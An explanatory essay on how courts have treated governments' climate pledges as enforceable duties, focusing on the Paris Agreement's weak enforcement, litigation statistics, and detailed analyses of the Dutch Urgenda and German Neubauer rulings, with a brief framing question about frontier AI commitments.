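# How courts have turned governments' own climate commitments into enforceable duties, and whether the same could happen with frontier AI

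## Self-set climate pledges and how they reach a court

Climate lawsuits against governments seek to make a state cut its greenhouse gas emissions or keep a promise to cut them. These promises are mostly self-set pledges, meaning targets and policies that a government chose for itself, whether or not they are legally binding. No international body can make a country meet its pledge or raise it, but since 2015 judges in several countries have read such pledges together with human rights law and climate science and ordered their governments to do more. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland on similar grounds. Governments have since begun to make promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No international body can enforce those promises either, so the climate cases are the natural precedent for anyone who hopes a court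 might do so.

### A treaty without an enforcer

The parties to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 agreed to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate but took on very few measurable obligations. Developed countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, as the law professor Bodansky (2021) explains in *Paris Agreement*, an introductory note for the UN's online law library. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 instead set binding limits for developed countries and created a compliance system with an enforcement branch, but relatively few countries would accept a second round of limits. By 2013 negotiators had replaced the word "commitments" with "contributions", which left open whether the pledges would be legally binding.

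The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* of December 2015 sets a common goal and lets each country decide how to contribute to it. Article 2 commits the parties to holding warming "well below" 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Under Article 4, every party must file a "nationally determined contribution" every five years and pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" it, but on Bodansky's reading it has no legal obligation to succeed. Each country sets its own target without needing anyone else's approval. Article 4 does include an expectation that each contribution will go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but each government judges for itself how ambitious it can be.

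A missed target leads mainly to reporting and review. Countries report their emissions and progress, experts review the reports, and other governments discuss them. Article 13 requires this process to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". Every five years the parties assess their collective progress, but not that of individual countries. Article 15 requires the twelve-member compliance committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the committee can open proceedings on its own initiative only in narrow circumstances, such as when a country files no contribution at all. It has no grounds to act if a country files a weak target on time, reports honestly and then misses the target.

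Other states also have little power to enforce a pledge. Article 24 applies the dispute procedure of the 1992 convention, under which one state can take another to an international court or tribunal only if both have agreed. A government can also withdraw from the agreement on a year's notice once it has been a party for three years. In July 2025, however, the International Court of Justice held in a non-binding advisory opinion that states are not wholly free to choose their targets. According to *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a report on the news site Earth.org, governments must exercise due diligence so that their contributions together can limit warming to 1.5 °C.

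### Four forms of commitment

What a national court can do with a pledge depends largely on its form. The loosest form is a political statement, such as a speech or a line in a summit declaration. President Lula's promise to end illegal deforestation in Brazil by 2030 began as one. An adopted policy is a plan that ministers have formally approved, such as Ireland's 2017 National Mitigation Plan. A statute, such as the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, is firmer because ministers cannot drop the target without going back to parliament. Governments also file targets under treaties, as every party to the Paris Agreement does. The weight of these targets in a national court varies, because courts in some countries apply treaties directly, while in others a treaty has no domestic force until parliament legislates.

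The same target can take several of these forms, or lose them. In 2021 President Biden pledged to halve US emissions from 2005 levels by 2030, and the United States filed a matching target under the Paris Agreement. *Let the courts decide?*, a study by Bookman, Doyle and colleagues for the intergovernmental democracy institute International IDEA, recounts how in January 2025 President Trump took the country out of the agreement for the second time. Congress had never written the target into a statute, so nothing then remained in domestic law for a court to hold the government to.

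A pledge is easiest for a judge to work with when it is written into a statute, because judges already apply statutes. Less formal pledges still matter as evidence. A government that has said publicly for years that emissions must fall by a certain amount to avoid disaster will struggle to convince a court that it did not know of the danger, or that nobody could say how large a cut was necessary.

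### The science that both sides accept

Most of that knowledge comes through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body in which scientists assess published climate research for governments. In 2022, for example, the panel estimated that global emissions would have to fall 43 percent from 2019 levels by 2030 to keep the 1.5 °C limit within reach. The panel's findings are useful in court as much for political reasons as for scientific ones. Governments endorse its conclusions, and Bookman and colleagues point out that those governments range from oil exporters to small islands at risk from rising seas. A state that disputes an IPCC finding in court is therefore disputing something its own delegates accepted. The findings have also become more certain. In 1995 the panel reported only "a discernible human influence on global climate", but by 2021 it called human warming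 of the atmosphere, ocean and land "unequivocal".

Many suits rely on a carbon budget, which is the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying under a given temperature limit. In 2021, the IPCC put the budget for an even chance of staying under 1.5 °C at about 500 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2020, when the world was emitting roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. Physics determines the global budget, but how to divide it among countries is a question of fairness on which governments have never agreed. A judge who has to decide whether one country's target is too low must find a way to do so without an agreed division.

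### Getting through the courtroom door

Besides the science and a pledge, a claimant needs a duty that the court already has the power to enforce, and human rights law has been the most common source of one. It includes positive obligations, which require a state to act to protect people, beyond refraining from harming them. In 2004, for example, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip near Istanbul, because officials had known of the danger and done too little for the people living beside it. Climate claimants argue that warming is the same kind of case on a much larger scale. *Human Rights*, a chapter by Wewerinke-Singh and Maxwell in a Cambridge handbook on climate litigation, describes the central allegation as being that the state knows, or ought to know, of severe and foreseeable harm and has failed to take reasonable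 and appropriate measures against it. Other areas of law can also supply the duty, and Irish and French judges have ruled against their governments under ordinary administrative law and, in one French case, under a rule about ecological damage.

A court must first settle two questions, standing and justiciability. Standing is the right of a particular person or group to bring a claim. In the Swiss case of 2024, the European Court accepted the claim of an association of older women but refused those of four individual members. Justiciability is whether a court may decide the question at all. In 2020, a Canadian federal judge threw out a suit by fifteen young people because the judge considered national climate policy a matter for politicians, but in 2023 an appeal court let part of the suit go ahead. Wewerinke-Singh and Maxwell list courts in the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium, Colombia and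 Nepal, among others, that have treated such questions as fit for judges, while some North American courts have declined to hear them. They also note that fewer courts have taken the harder step of assessing whether a state's overall effort is enough.

Most of the relevant suits are framework cases, which challenge the ambition or implementation of a government's or company's whole climate policy rather than one project, such as a coal mine. One example is the Dutch environmental group Urgenda's suit over the Netherlands' national emissions.

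Framework cases can challenge the ambition of a government's climate target, its implementation, or both. In an ambition suit, the claimant argues that the target is too low, as seven young activists in Taiwan have done in suing their government over its 2030 targets. To rule for the claimant, a judge needs a standard from outside the government's own policy and has to explain why a court may prefer it to the one elected politicians chose. In an implementation suit, the claimant argues that the government is not on course to meet a target it already has, as the French coastal town of Grande-Synthe did in its case against the French state. These suits are easier to win because the judge only has to compare the target with the policies meant to reach it. However, a government that sets itself a modest target is unlikely to lose one.

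### How many cases, and who wins

The June 2026 edition of *Global trends in climate change litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026) counts more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986. The Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics publishes the survey every year, drawing mainly on a database at Columbia University's Sabin Center. Over three quarters of the cases date from 2015 or later, and 2,078 of the total were filed in the United States. Most of the cases counted do not concern national targets. The count includes disputes over permits, misleading advertising and illegal logging, as well as suits by opponents of climate policy.

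Framework cases against governments are a small part of climate litigation, with at least 163 between 2015 and 2025. Top courts have decided at least 49 of them. The outcome favoured climate action in 18 and did not in 31. Climate suits against governments as a whole have succeeded more often. Setzer and Higham found 215 that had reached a top court, and more than half of the decisions favoured climate action.

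These numbers are less clear-cut than they look. The survey counts any outcome from a top court, including a ruling on a preliminary point or a refusal to hear the case, so an entry among the 31 need not mean that judges examined a target and found it good enough. An entry's classification can also change as appeals proceed. The category is loosely defined too, since the UK success that the survey links to in its discussion of framework cases, *Finch v. Surrey County Council*, concerned permission for one oil site. Even a defeat can be useful. Setzer and Higham give the example of a complaint by children to a UN committee, which dismissed it but clarified several points of international law.

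Most of the recent growth in the total number of recorded cases must come from wider coverage and differences in counting. Bookman and colleagues counted 3,096 cases in June 2025, and the Grantham total, which uses the same database, had passed 3,600 by the end of that year. Yet claimants filed only 249 new cases in the whole of 2025. Brazil's total rose from 88 to 354, and Germany's rose from 65 to 121 after researchers added 48 cases from a dataset in Hamburg.

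The 18 favourable outcomes out of 49 show that wins against a government's whole climate policy are neither flukes nor the norm, but they don't predict how the next suit will end. Claimants have done strikingly well in the top courts of South and Southeast Asia, where several constitutions protect the environment, and comparatively badly in North America. A favourable outcome can also be anything from an order to write a better plan to an order to cut emissions by a fixed percentage, and the count doesn't measure whether emissions then fell.

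The main rulings, with some of the defeats, are these:

- **June 2015:** The Hague District Court orders the Netherlands to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by 2020 (*Urgenda*).
- **December 2019:** The Dutch Supreme Court upholds the *Urgenda* order.
- **January 2020:** A US federal appeals court turns away 21 young claimants for lack of standing (*Juliana v. United States*).
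- **July 2020:** The Supreme Court of Ireland quashes the national mitigation plan as too vague (*Friends of the Irish Environment*).
- **March 2021:** Germany's Federal Constitutional Court finds the national climate statute partly unconstitutional for lack of adequate targets after 2030 (*Neubauer*).
- **May 2021:** The Hague District Court orders the oil company Shell to cut emissions by 45 percent by 2030 (*Milieudefensie v. Shell*); an appeal court overturns the order in November 2024.
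- **July 2021:** France's highest administrative court orders the government to take further measures to meet its 2030 target (*Grande-Synthe*).
- **November 2023:** The Brussels Court of Appeal orders Belgian authorities to cut emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 (*Klimaatzaak*).
- **April 2024:** The European Court of Human Rights finds that Switzerland's climate policy violates the right to private and family life (*KlimaSeniorinnen*), and on the same day dismisses two other climate complaints.
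- **August 2024:** South Korea's Constitutional Court rules that the national climate statute needs targets for the years 2031 to 2049.
- **January 2026:** The Hague District Court finds that the Netherlands has violated the rights of the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean; the government appeals.

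## Urgenda: how Dutch courts arrived at a 25 percent minimum

Urgenda is a Dutch foundation that campaigns for a faster move to a sustainable society. It asked the courts to make the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 40 percent, or at least 25 percent, from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. In June 2015 The Hague District Court ordered a cut of at least 25 percent. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) describes this as the first time any court had ordered a state to limit emissions for reasons other than a statutory mandate. The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) upheld the order, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) rejected the state's final appeal on 20 December 2019, with about a year left to comply.

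The state conceded that warming was dangerous, that emissions had to fall steeply and that the Netherlands had to contribute. By 2018 it had a target of cutting emissions by 49 percent by 2030, which Urgenda endorsed, and the two sides agreed on a cut of 80 to 95 percent by 2050. They disagreed about how much to cut by 2020, because the government wanted to go no further than the EU's joint target of 20 percent.

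### From negligence to human rights

The District Court decided the case under the ordinary Dutch law of negligence. Article 6:162 of the Civil Code makes it unlawful to fall short of the care that people owe one another. For dangerous situations, Dutch judges use a test from a 1965 case about an open cellar hatch in a café, which considers how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to prevent. The District Court applied this test to national climate policy and also considered the state's freedom to make policy. It found the harm grave and highly likely, and the state had not argued that a deeper cut would be unaffordable. The judges thought that a foundation could not invoke human rights directly because it has no life or family of its own to protect, so they used those rights only as a guide to how much care the state owed.

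Urgenda appealed on that last point and won. The District Court had relied on Article 34 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Court of Appeal held in paragraph 35 of its judgment that this article governs only who may complain to the European Court in Strasbourg. In Dutch courts, Dutch law applies, and it lets an interest group sue on behalf of the people whose rights are at stake. The Court of Appeal therefore decided the case under Article 2 of the Convention, which protects life, and Article 8, which protects private and family life, without ruling on negligence.

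The change made the order harder for the Dutch state to resist and easier for courts in other countries to copy. Dutch judges cannot test a statute against constitutional rights, but they can test it against a binding human rights treaty, according to the University of Victoria's case summary, *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*. When the state protested that emissions policy belonged to parliament, the judges could answer that the Dutch constitution required them to apply the Convention. The Convention also binds dozens of other states, whereas the cellar-hatch test is part of Dutch law. Relying on the Convention brought some legal uncertainty, because the European Court had not yet decided a climate case. The Supreme Court could have asked it for an advisory opinion but thought the answer clear enough, and both parties wanted a ruling before the end of 2019 (paragraphs 5.6.3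 and 5.6.4).

### The argument in outline

The Supreme Court reviews points of law and checks that the reasoning below makes sense, so it took the facts as the Court of Appeal had found them. Its argument runs as follows, with the paragraphs of the judgment in parentheses:

1. Climate change is a real and immediate risk to people in the Netherlands, so Articles 2 and 8 oblige the state to act (4.1–5.6.2).
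2. Every state must do its part against that risk, however small its share of world emissions (5.7.1–5.8).
3. Rules that bind nobody can still determine the size of that part if they express very wide agreement, but only in clear-cut cases (6.3–6.6).
4. Governments and scientists agreed that developed countries had to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020 (7.2.1–7.2.11).
5. The range applied to the Netherlands individually (7.3.1–7.3.6).
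6. The state had dropped its own 30 percent target and never showed that 20 percent was responsible (7.4.1–7.5.3).
7. A court may order the state to reach a result and leave the means to the state (8.1–8.3.5).

### A danger decades away

Under Article 2 a state must take suitable steps once it knows of a "real and immediate risk" to life. The state argued that climate change was too general a danger to qualify, since its causes and effects are global, and that the Convention does not protect the environment as such. Drawing on the European Court's case law, the Supreme Court answered that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if it will not strike soon (5.2.2). In *Taşkin v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court had applied Article 8 to pollution that might not appear for twenty to fifty years. The duty also applies when the danger threatens a whole population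 (5.3.1) or may never materialise (5.3.2). Rising seas could make part of the Netherlands uninhabitable, and the Supreme Court said the state would plainly have to act if the problem were purely Dutch (5.6.2).

Once such a risk exists, a state must act. Its margin of appreciation, the room for choice that the European Court leaves to states, covers only which measures to take, and these must be reasonable and suitable (5.3.2). The Convention may not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the state (5.3.4). The Dutch state also pointed to its adaptation measures, such as higher dikes, but it had not shown that these could avert the worst consequences (7.5.2).

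This was the easiest part of the case factually, because the state accepted the science. The law was less settled, because the older cases concerned local dangers, such as a rubbish tip or a mudslide, where one government could remove the hazard or move people away, whereas the Netherlands cannot stop climate change on its own.

### Half a percent of the world's emissions

The Netherlands emitted about 0.5 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, and the state argued that a deeper cut would have no measurable effect on temperature. The Supreme Court replied that whoever causes part of a harm is responsible for that part, whatever the others do. It based this partial responsibility on the UNFCCC, under which every party is expected to act according to its responsibilities and means, and on the "no harm" principle, under which states must not damage one another. It also cited the UN's International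 Law Commission, which gives the example of several states that each pollute the same river and are each responsible for their own conduct (5.7.6).

The Court also reasoned that if one country could excuse itself by pointing to its small share of emissions or to the inaction of others, almost any other country could do the same (5.7.7). The Court of Appeal had already noted that Urgenda could not realistically bring every government before a Dutch court. And because the remaining carbon budget is finite, each tonne a country avoids emitting leaves slightly more of it, so "no reduction is negligible" (5.7.8).

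All this shows that a Dutch emissions cut does some good, but not that it would save any particular Dutch resident from harm. That gap might have defeated a claim for damages. Urgenda, however, wanted an order to prevent harm, and the Court of Appeal held in paragraph 64 that a real risk is enough for such an order.

In a stronger form of the objection, the state argued that a Dutch cut might achieve nothing. Power stations and heavy industry in the EU need an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the EU caps the total number of allowances. If a Dutch power station closes, a plant elsewhere can use the allowances this frees up, which is known as the waterbed effect. The Court of Appeal gave two answers (paragraphs 55 and 56). The first was that other governments also had a duty to cut, and that several, including Germany and the United Kingdom, were well ahead of the Netherlands. This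 answer is weak, because companies use the allowances, and a neighbouring government's ambition does not by itself stop them. The second answer was better and relied on reports Urgenda had filed, including one by the Danish Council on Climate Change. According to these reports, a surplus of unused allowances and a reserve that absorbs part of it would rule out a waterbed effect before 2050. The state did not rebut the reports and lost the point for lack of evidence, so a government that brought evidence could do better.

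### How a range that bound nobody came to count

A country's duty to do its part does not specify how large that part is, and the Supreme Court accepted that dividing the work is in principle a matter for politics (6.2). But a state that did nothing would obviously be in breach, so there must be some lower limit that a court can recognise (6.3). The rest of the judgment depends on the Court's holding that a judge must identify a country's minimum fair share when states and scientists agree widely enough about who should do how much to make this possible, even if their agreement is not binding. The minimum fair share is the smallest contribution to the global effort that the country is clearly obliged to make.

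For this the Court relied on the "common ground" method that the European Court uses to interpret the Convention (5.4.2). In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about trade unions, the European Court held that it could interpret Convention rights using other international instruments, including ones the defendant state had not ratified, if these showed common ground in modern societies. The method helped settle what a right covers in that case, whereas the Dutch court used it to set a quantity, which is much more specific. The European Court had, however, also consulted the World Health Organization's noise standards in a 2010 case against Croatia.

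The Supreme Court also limited the method. A judge needs objective grounds from which to derive a concrete standard (6.4) and must show restraint, especially with non-binding rules, so that only "clear-cut cases" qualify (6.6). The state must also be able to explain how its policy keeps it above its minimum (6.5).

The Court's evidence of agreement begins with the IPCC's report of 2007, which compared scenarios for stabilising greenhouse gases at different levels. In the most ambitious group, the only one meant to keep warming to 2 °C, developed countries emitted 25 to 40 percent less in 2020 than in 1990. The Court then followed the range through the annual climate conferences (7.2.2 and 7.2.3):

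- **Bali, 2007:** The action plan recognises the need for deep cuts and refers to the IPCC's scenarios.
- **Cancún, 2010:** The parties to the Kyoto Protocol cite the range and urge developed countries to raise their targets in line with it.
- **Durban, 2011:** The same parties state the aim of cutting developed countries' emissions by "at least" 25 to 40 percent.
- **Doha, 2012:** They call on developed countries to raise their own targets to at least that level.
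- **Warsaw, Lima and Paris, 2013 to 2015:** Further resolutions repeat the call.

EU institutions had meanwhile said more than once that a 30 percent cut was scientifically necessary (7.2.6). The Supreme Court concluded that there was a high degree of consensus on a cut of at least 25 to 40 percent, and that this consensus was "common ground" as the European Court uses the term (7.2.11).

The record is less clear than this suggests. The Bali reference also covered looser scenarios, with cuts from 10 percent upwards, as the District Court had noticed. The resolutions at Cancún, Durban and Doha came from the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never joined. And the governments that kept calling the range necessary were unwilling to promise it. The EU committed itself to 20 percent and offered 30 only if other developed countries made comparable cuts, which they did not. The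 Court reasoned that governments avoid binding promises for political reasons, including negotiating strategy (6.2), so their reluctance does not show that they thought a smaller cut would be enough. That reasoning is convincing about what governments knew, but less convincing as a basis for saying that they had agreed how to divide the cuts.

The state also objected that the IPCC's next report, of 2013 and 2014, had made the range obsolete by describing other routes to 2 °C. But 87 percent of those routes relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and no technology could do that on anything like the necessary scale. The new report contained no figures for 2020 because it dealt with later years, and governments kept citing the old range after the report appeared (7.2.4 and 7.2.5).

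### From the group to one country

The IPCC's range was for developed countries as a group, so the state objected that nobody had assigned 25 percent to the Netherlands. It said it met all its obligations by meeting the targets the EU had assigned, which were cuts from 2005 levels of 21 percent for companies in the trading system and 16 percent for the rest of the economy. The Supreme Court held that climate treaties make each state individually responsible, so the range in principle applies to every country in the group unless those countries have agreed to divide it differently (7.3.2). The state did not claim that they had. The EU's internal division did not count as such an agreement, and EU law allows member states to do more (7.3.3).

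Strictly, this does not follow, because the group could meet the average even if some members did less than 25 percent, as long as others did more. The courts relied on facts about the Netherlands to justify applying the figure to it. Its income per head was among the highest in the group, and the EU had given it one of the largest percentages of any member state. Thirty-three countries emitted more in total, but only nine of these emitted more per person, none of them in the EU. The Netherlands' share is at least average whether the effort is divided by wealth or by emissions per head, and the state gave no reason for a smaller one (7.3.4). A poorer developed country might have had such a reason.

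### What the abandoned 30 percent target proved

Until 2011 the Netherlands had a more ambitious target than the one it later defended in court. A 2007 government programme aimed to cut emissions by 30 percent by 2020. In October 2009 the environment minister told parliament that the cuts developed countries were offering fell short of the 25 to 40 percent needed "to stay on a credible track" towards 2 °C. After 2011 the state followed the EU's 20 percent target instead. It never gave a scientific reason for the change, and it argued in court that faster cuts after 2020 would lead to the same result.

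The Supreme Court would not accept without further explanation that the state could catch up later (7.4.2–7.4.6). The state had said only that there "are certainly possibilities" for doing so. Emissions in the meantime use up the carbon budget, so a later start requires steeper cuts, at greater cost and risk. The state's own later targets also weakened its case. It had derived its 49 percent target for 2030 from a line to 95 percent in 2050, and when the Court of Appeal asked where that line stood in 2020, the state answered 28 percent. (A straight line through the two targets gives 26 percent, which is still above 25.)

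None of the three courts treated the government's old 30 percent target as binding. The District Court expressly considered it and found no reason in it to order more than 25 percent. The higher courts used the target as evidence. The Court of Appeal inferred from it, and from the minister's letter, that the state had not believed in a smaller cut (paragraph 52). The Supreme Court added that the state had evidently read the group's range as applying to itself (7.3.2). The target also undercut the state's argument that 25 percent was too heavy a burden at such short notice, since the government had once planned to do more by the same date (7.5.3).

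It also made the state's failure to explain itself more damaging. Any state must be able to explain how its policy keeps it above its minimum. A state that has called a smaller cut inadequate must also explain what has changed, which the Netherlands could not do.

The state would probably have lost even if it had never adopted the 30 percent target. The conference resolutions, the country's wealth and its emissions per head would have been the same. The targets for 2030 and 2050 would still have implied a cut of more than 25 percent in 2020, and the state would still have had to explain why 20 percent was enough. But it could have argued that it had always thought the range unsuitable for the Netherlands, or a 25 percent cut unworkable by 2020, and judges who may intervene only in clear-cut cases would have found this harder to reject.

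If the Netherlands had set a 30 percent target but there had been no international agreement on the range, Urgenda would probably have lost. The target would have shown only what one government had once preferred, which is not enough to establish a minimum fair share. The international consensus therefore mattered more than the pledge. The pledge still had an awkward effect, because a government that sets an ambitious target and later abandons it is worse off in court than one that never set it.

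### Why 25, and what it meant in tonnes

Urgenda had asked for 40 percent, the top of the range. The District Court held that the state's discretion ruled out an order above 25 percent, but that any smaller cut would breach its duty of care. Urgenda did not appeal against this, so the Court of Appeal could not have awarded more (paragraphs 3.9 and 75). The bottom of the range, 25 percent, also suits the idea of a minimum fair share, because people who think 40 percent is necessary and people who think 25 is sufficient can both accept 25 as a minimum. It offers only modest safety, since the IPCC's scenario gave just a better-than-even chance of staying under 2 °C, and by the time of the appeal governments were already aiming for 1.5 °C (paragraph 50).

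The government's programme of 2007 equated a 30 percent cut with a ceiling of 150 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. That implies emissions of about 214 million tonnes in 1990, from which the other percentages follow:

| Cut from 1990 | Where the figure comes from | Million tonnes cut | Million tonnes left in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | The state's best forecast in 2015 | 36 | 178 |
| 20% | The EU's joint target, applied to the Netherlands | 43 | 171 |
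| 25% | The court order | 54 | 161 |
| 30% | The Dutch target until 2011 | 64 | 150 |
| 40% | The top of the IPCC's range | 86 | 129 |

On these numbers, the order required the state to cut emissions by about 17 million tonnes more than it was expecting in 2015. During the appeal, the forecast reduction for 2020 rose to 23 percent, largely because Dutch researchers adopted newer IPCC guidelines and revised past emissions upwards, including those of 1990. Under a 25 percent target, every million tonnes added to the 1990 figure allows another 750,000 tonnes of emissions in 2020. The Energy Research Centre of the Netherlands pointed out that the new 23 percent scenario was worse for the climate than the old 17 percent one. The state noted that it was now close to the target, but the forecast had a margin of 19 to 27 percent, and the Court of Appeal considered that much uncertainty unacceptable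 with so much at stake (paragraph 73).

The order also did not match the courts' main concern, which was the total amount of greenhouse gas that builds up in the atmosphere. It limited emissions only at a single date, so a country could comply by emitting heavily for years and then cutting sharply at the end. The Netherlands did meet the target, mostly because of circumstances that had little to do with the order.

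### Ordering a result without ordering a law

The state's last objection was that the order amounted to an instruction to legislate, which Dutch courts may not give. The Supreme Court explained that this ban exists because judges should stay out of the political decision whether to enact a particular law, and because a civil judgment binds only the parties to the case, while a law binds everyone (8.2.3–8.2.5). It held that neither reason applies when a court sets a goal and leaves the legislature to decide what to enact (8.2.6 and 8.2.7). The government could tax fuel, close coal-fired power stations or choose other measures.

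The distinction is weaker than it sounds, because if parliament has to pass a law to comply, the order does constrain it. When the state argued that many of the available measures would need legislation, the Court replied only that the state could choose which measures to take. The Court's better, more general answer was that government and parliament have wide discretion over emissions, but judges decide whether they have stayed within the law, which in the Netherlands includes the Convention (8.3.2 and 8.3.3). It called the situation exceptional because the state itself acknowledged the grave danger, and scientists and governments broadly agreed on the minimum (8.3.4). A judge in a country that does not apply treaties directly would need another source of authority for such an order.

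## Neubauer: protecting future freedom by requiring targets after 2030

The central issue in the German climate case of 2021 was how emissions would be cut after 2030. The Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 required a cut of at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, with annual limits for each sector until then, and set a long-term goal of greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050. For the two decades in between, it required only that the government set further, falling limits in 2025. Luisa Neubauer, a young climate activist, 44 other people and two environmental associations challenged the Act in four constitutional complaints.

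The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) rejected most of the complainants' arguments. It left the 55 percent target in force and found no breach of the state's duty to protect life and health. But all eight judges agreed that the Act violated the freedom of the complainants living in Germany, because parliament had made drastic restrictions after 2030 more likely by allowing generous emissions until then, and had done too little to prepare for those restrictions.

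### The claim about life and health

The complainants relied mainly on the rights to life, health and property in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. These rights carry duties of protection, the German counterpart of the positive obligations in *Urgenda*. The court accepted that the duties cover climate change and that Germany cannot excuse itself by pointing to its 2 percent share of world emissions.

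However, German judges review such duties lightly, because a state can protect people in many ways and parliament must choose among them. The court finds a breach only if the state has done nothing, has taken measures that are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or has fallen significantly short of the goal (paragraph 152). The Act passed this test because it aimed at neutrality, without which warming cannot stop, and required emissions to keep falling until then.

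The complainants argued that only a firm limit of 1.5 °C would protect them. The court replied that the IPCC's 2018 special report compares the harm at 1.5 °C and 2 °C but does not prove that the lower limit is necessary, because deciding how much warming to accept is a value judgement (paragraph 160). It also thought that Germany could reduce some of the remaining danger by adapting, for example with greener cities and better flood protection. The Dutch state had lost with a similar argument because it could not show that adaptation would be enough, whereas the German court in effect required the complainants to show that it would not be. Two studies forecast that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51 or 52 percent by 2030, but this did not help the complainants because the government still had time to close the gap.

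Fifteen complainants lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. The court described them as particularly exposed to warming but rejected their claims. It left open whether Germany has a duty to protect people abroad from climate change, but held that Germany would not have breached such a duty. These complainants also could not use the argument about freedom, because Germany's future climate restrictions will not apply to them (paragraph 132).

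### Restrictions that today's limits make likely

The successful argument was about harm that climate policy might cause, rather than harm from climate change itself. The complainants feared an "emergency stop", in which the state would have to force emissions down very quickly after 2030. Only one of the four complaints explicitly linked the burdens of such a stop to freedom in general, but the court examined the point in all four (paragraph 127).

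The Basic Law protects people's freedom to act, and almost everything people do still causes emissions. Article 20a of the Basic Law also obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, including for future generations, and the court held that this requires the state to help stop global warming. This obligation carries more weight as warming advances, so restrictions that would be excessive today may later become lawful, and even required. Every tonne of emissions that the law permits now uses up part of the carbon budget and brings those restrictions closer.

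How much the restrictions limit freedom also depends on when they are imposed. In the court's example (paragraph 121), a ban on vehicles that emit carbon dioxide would restrict people's freedom far less if a complete carbon-free transport system already existed. Building one takes many years, so a country that uses up its carbon budget early may have to impose the ban before the alternative is ready.

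The court's term for this is an "advance interference-like effect". An interference is a state measure that restricts a right, such as a ban. The limits in the 2019 Act permitted emissions and banned nothing that the complainants wanted to do in 2021, but they made harsher restrictions more likely later. This effect was legal as well as practical, because Article 20a would require the state to act once the budget ran low. "Intertemporal guarantees of freedom" means that basic rights protect a person's freedom over time. The state may not let people use so much of the budget now that a person has unreasonably little freedom left later in life. Unborn generations have no such rights under German law, so the complainants relied on what could happen in their own lifetimes (paragraph 109).

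Because the complainants framed the case as an interference with their freedom, parliament had to meet a stricter test. Parliament has wide leeway when the state has only failed to protect people, but when it interferes with their freedom, it must show that the interference is proportionate and compatible with the rest of the constitution, including Article 20a. Individuals cannot sue under Article 20a alone (paragraph 112), but the freedom claim let the complainants bring it into the case indirectly.

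### What remained of 6.7 gigatonnes

To judge how heavy the later burdens might be, the court turned to a national carbon budget from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a group of experts. The council began with the IPCC's estimates of the global budget and chose a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.75 °C. It then gave Germany a share based on its 1.1 percent of the world's population. The result was 6.7 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. The calculation in paragraphs 231 to 233 of the order runs as follows:

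| Step | Gigatonnes |
|---|---|
| National carbon dioxide budget from 2020 | 6.7 |
| All greenhouse gases that the Act allowed up to 2030 | about 7 |
| Carbon dioxide within that amount, at 88 percent | about 6.2 |
| Carbon dioxide left after 2030 | about 0.5 |

The third step is necessary because the Act's limits covered all greenhouse gases, but the budget covers only carbon dioxide. The court rounded more cautiously and put the remainder at less than 1 gigatonne. That amount would barely last another year, because Germany would still be emitting 45 percent of its 1990 level even if it met the target. The true remainder would be even smaller, because the Act's limits left out land use and international flights and shipping.

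The budget itself could be badly wrong. According to the IPCC, uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could move the global budget by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Germany's 1.1 percent share of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, so from this uncertainty alone the national budget could be anywhere from about 2 to about 11 gigatonnes. Uncertainty about past warming and about other greenhouse gases could each move the global budget by another 250 gigatonnes up or down.

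The court used the figure twice, with different results. It first asked whether the limits up to 2030 broke Article 20a by allowing too many emissions. To find a violation, the judges would have needed to be confident that Germany would exceed its budget. By the council's figure, emissions under the Act would use up nearly all of the budget, but not more, and the figure was too uncertain to serve as an exact benchmark (paragraphs 236 and 237).

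The court then asked whether the limits were proportionate, given their effect on freedom after 2030. A serious risk to that freedom was enough for this test. The budget might be larger or smaller than 6.7 gigatonnes, and Article 20a requires parliament to take account of sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm (paragraphs 228 and 229). The judges could not tell whether the later burdens would be unacceptable, but they held that the risk was significant and that parliament had to take precautions against it.

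A lower limit for 2030 would have required the court to choose a number, so it instead ordered better planning, which does not depend on knowing the exact budget. For example, if transport companies know early that their sector will be allowed only small amounts of emissions from a certain date, they have a reason to develop alternatives in time (paragraph 249). The Act did not ensure that they would know early enough. As the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains, the government had to draw up a new plan only once, in 2025, and that plan might come too late or not reach far enough ahead. The court also required parliament to set the later annual amounts itself or give the government more detailed rules for setting them.

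The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to amend the Act, and parliament did so in the summer of 2021. The court had imposed a largely procedural duty to set and update targets, leaving their substance to the political branches. It also required emissions to keep falling after 2030 and Germany to reach climate neutrality within the remaining carbon budget (paragraph 255). Unlike the Dutch order, the German order did not by itself require any extra cuts before 2030.

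### Parliament's own goal as a constitutional standard

Article 20a contains no temperature limit and leaves parliament to specify much of what it requires. Section 1 of the 2019 Act named the Paris Agreement's temperature goal as the Act's basis. The court read this as parliament's own definition of what Article 20a requires and tested the rest of the Act against it (paragraphs 208 to 210). Parliament may not have expected the court to use Section 1 this way.

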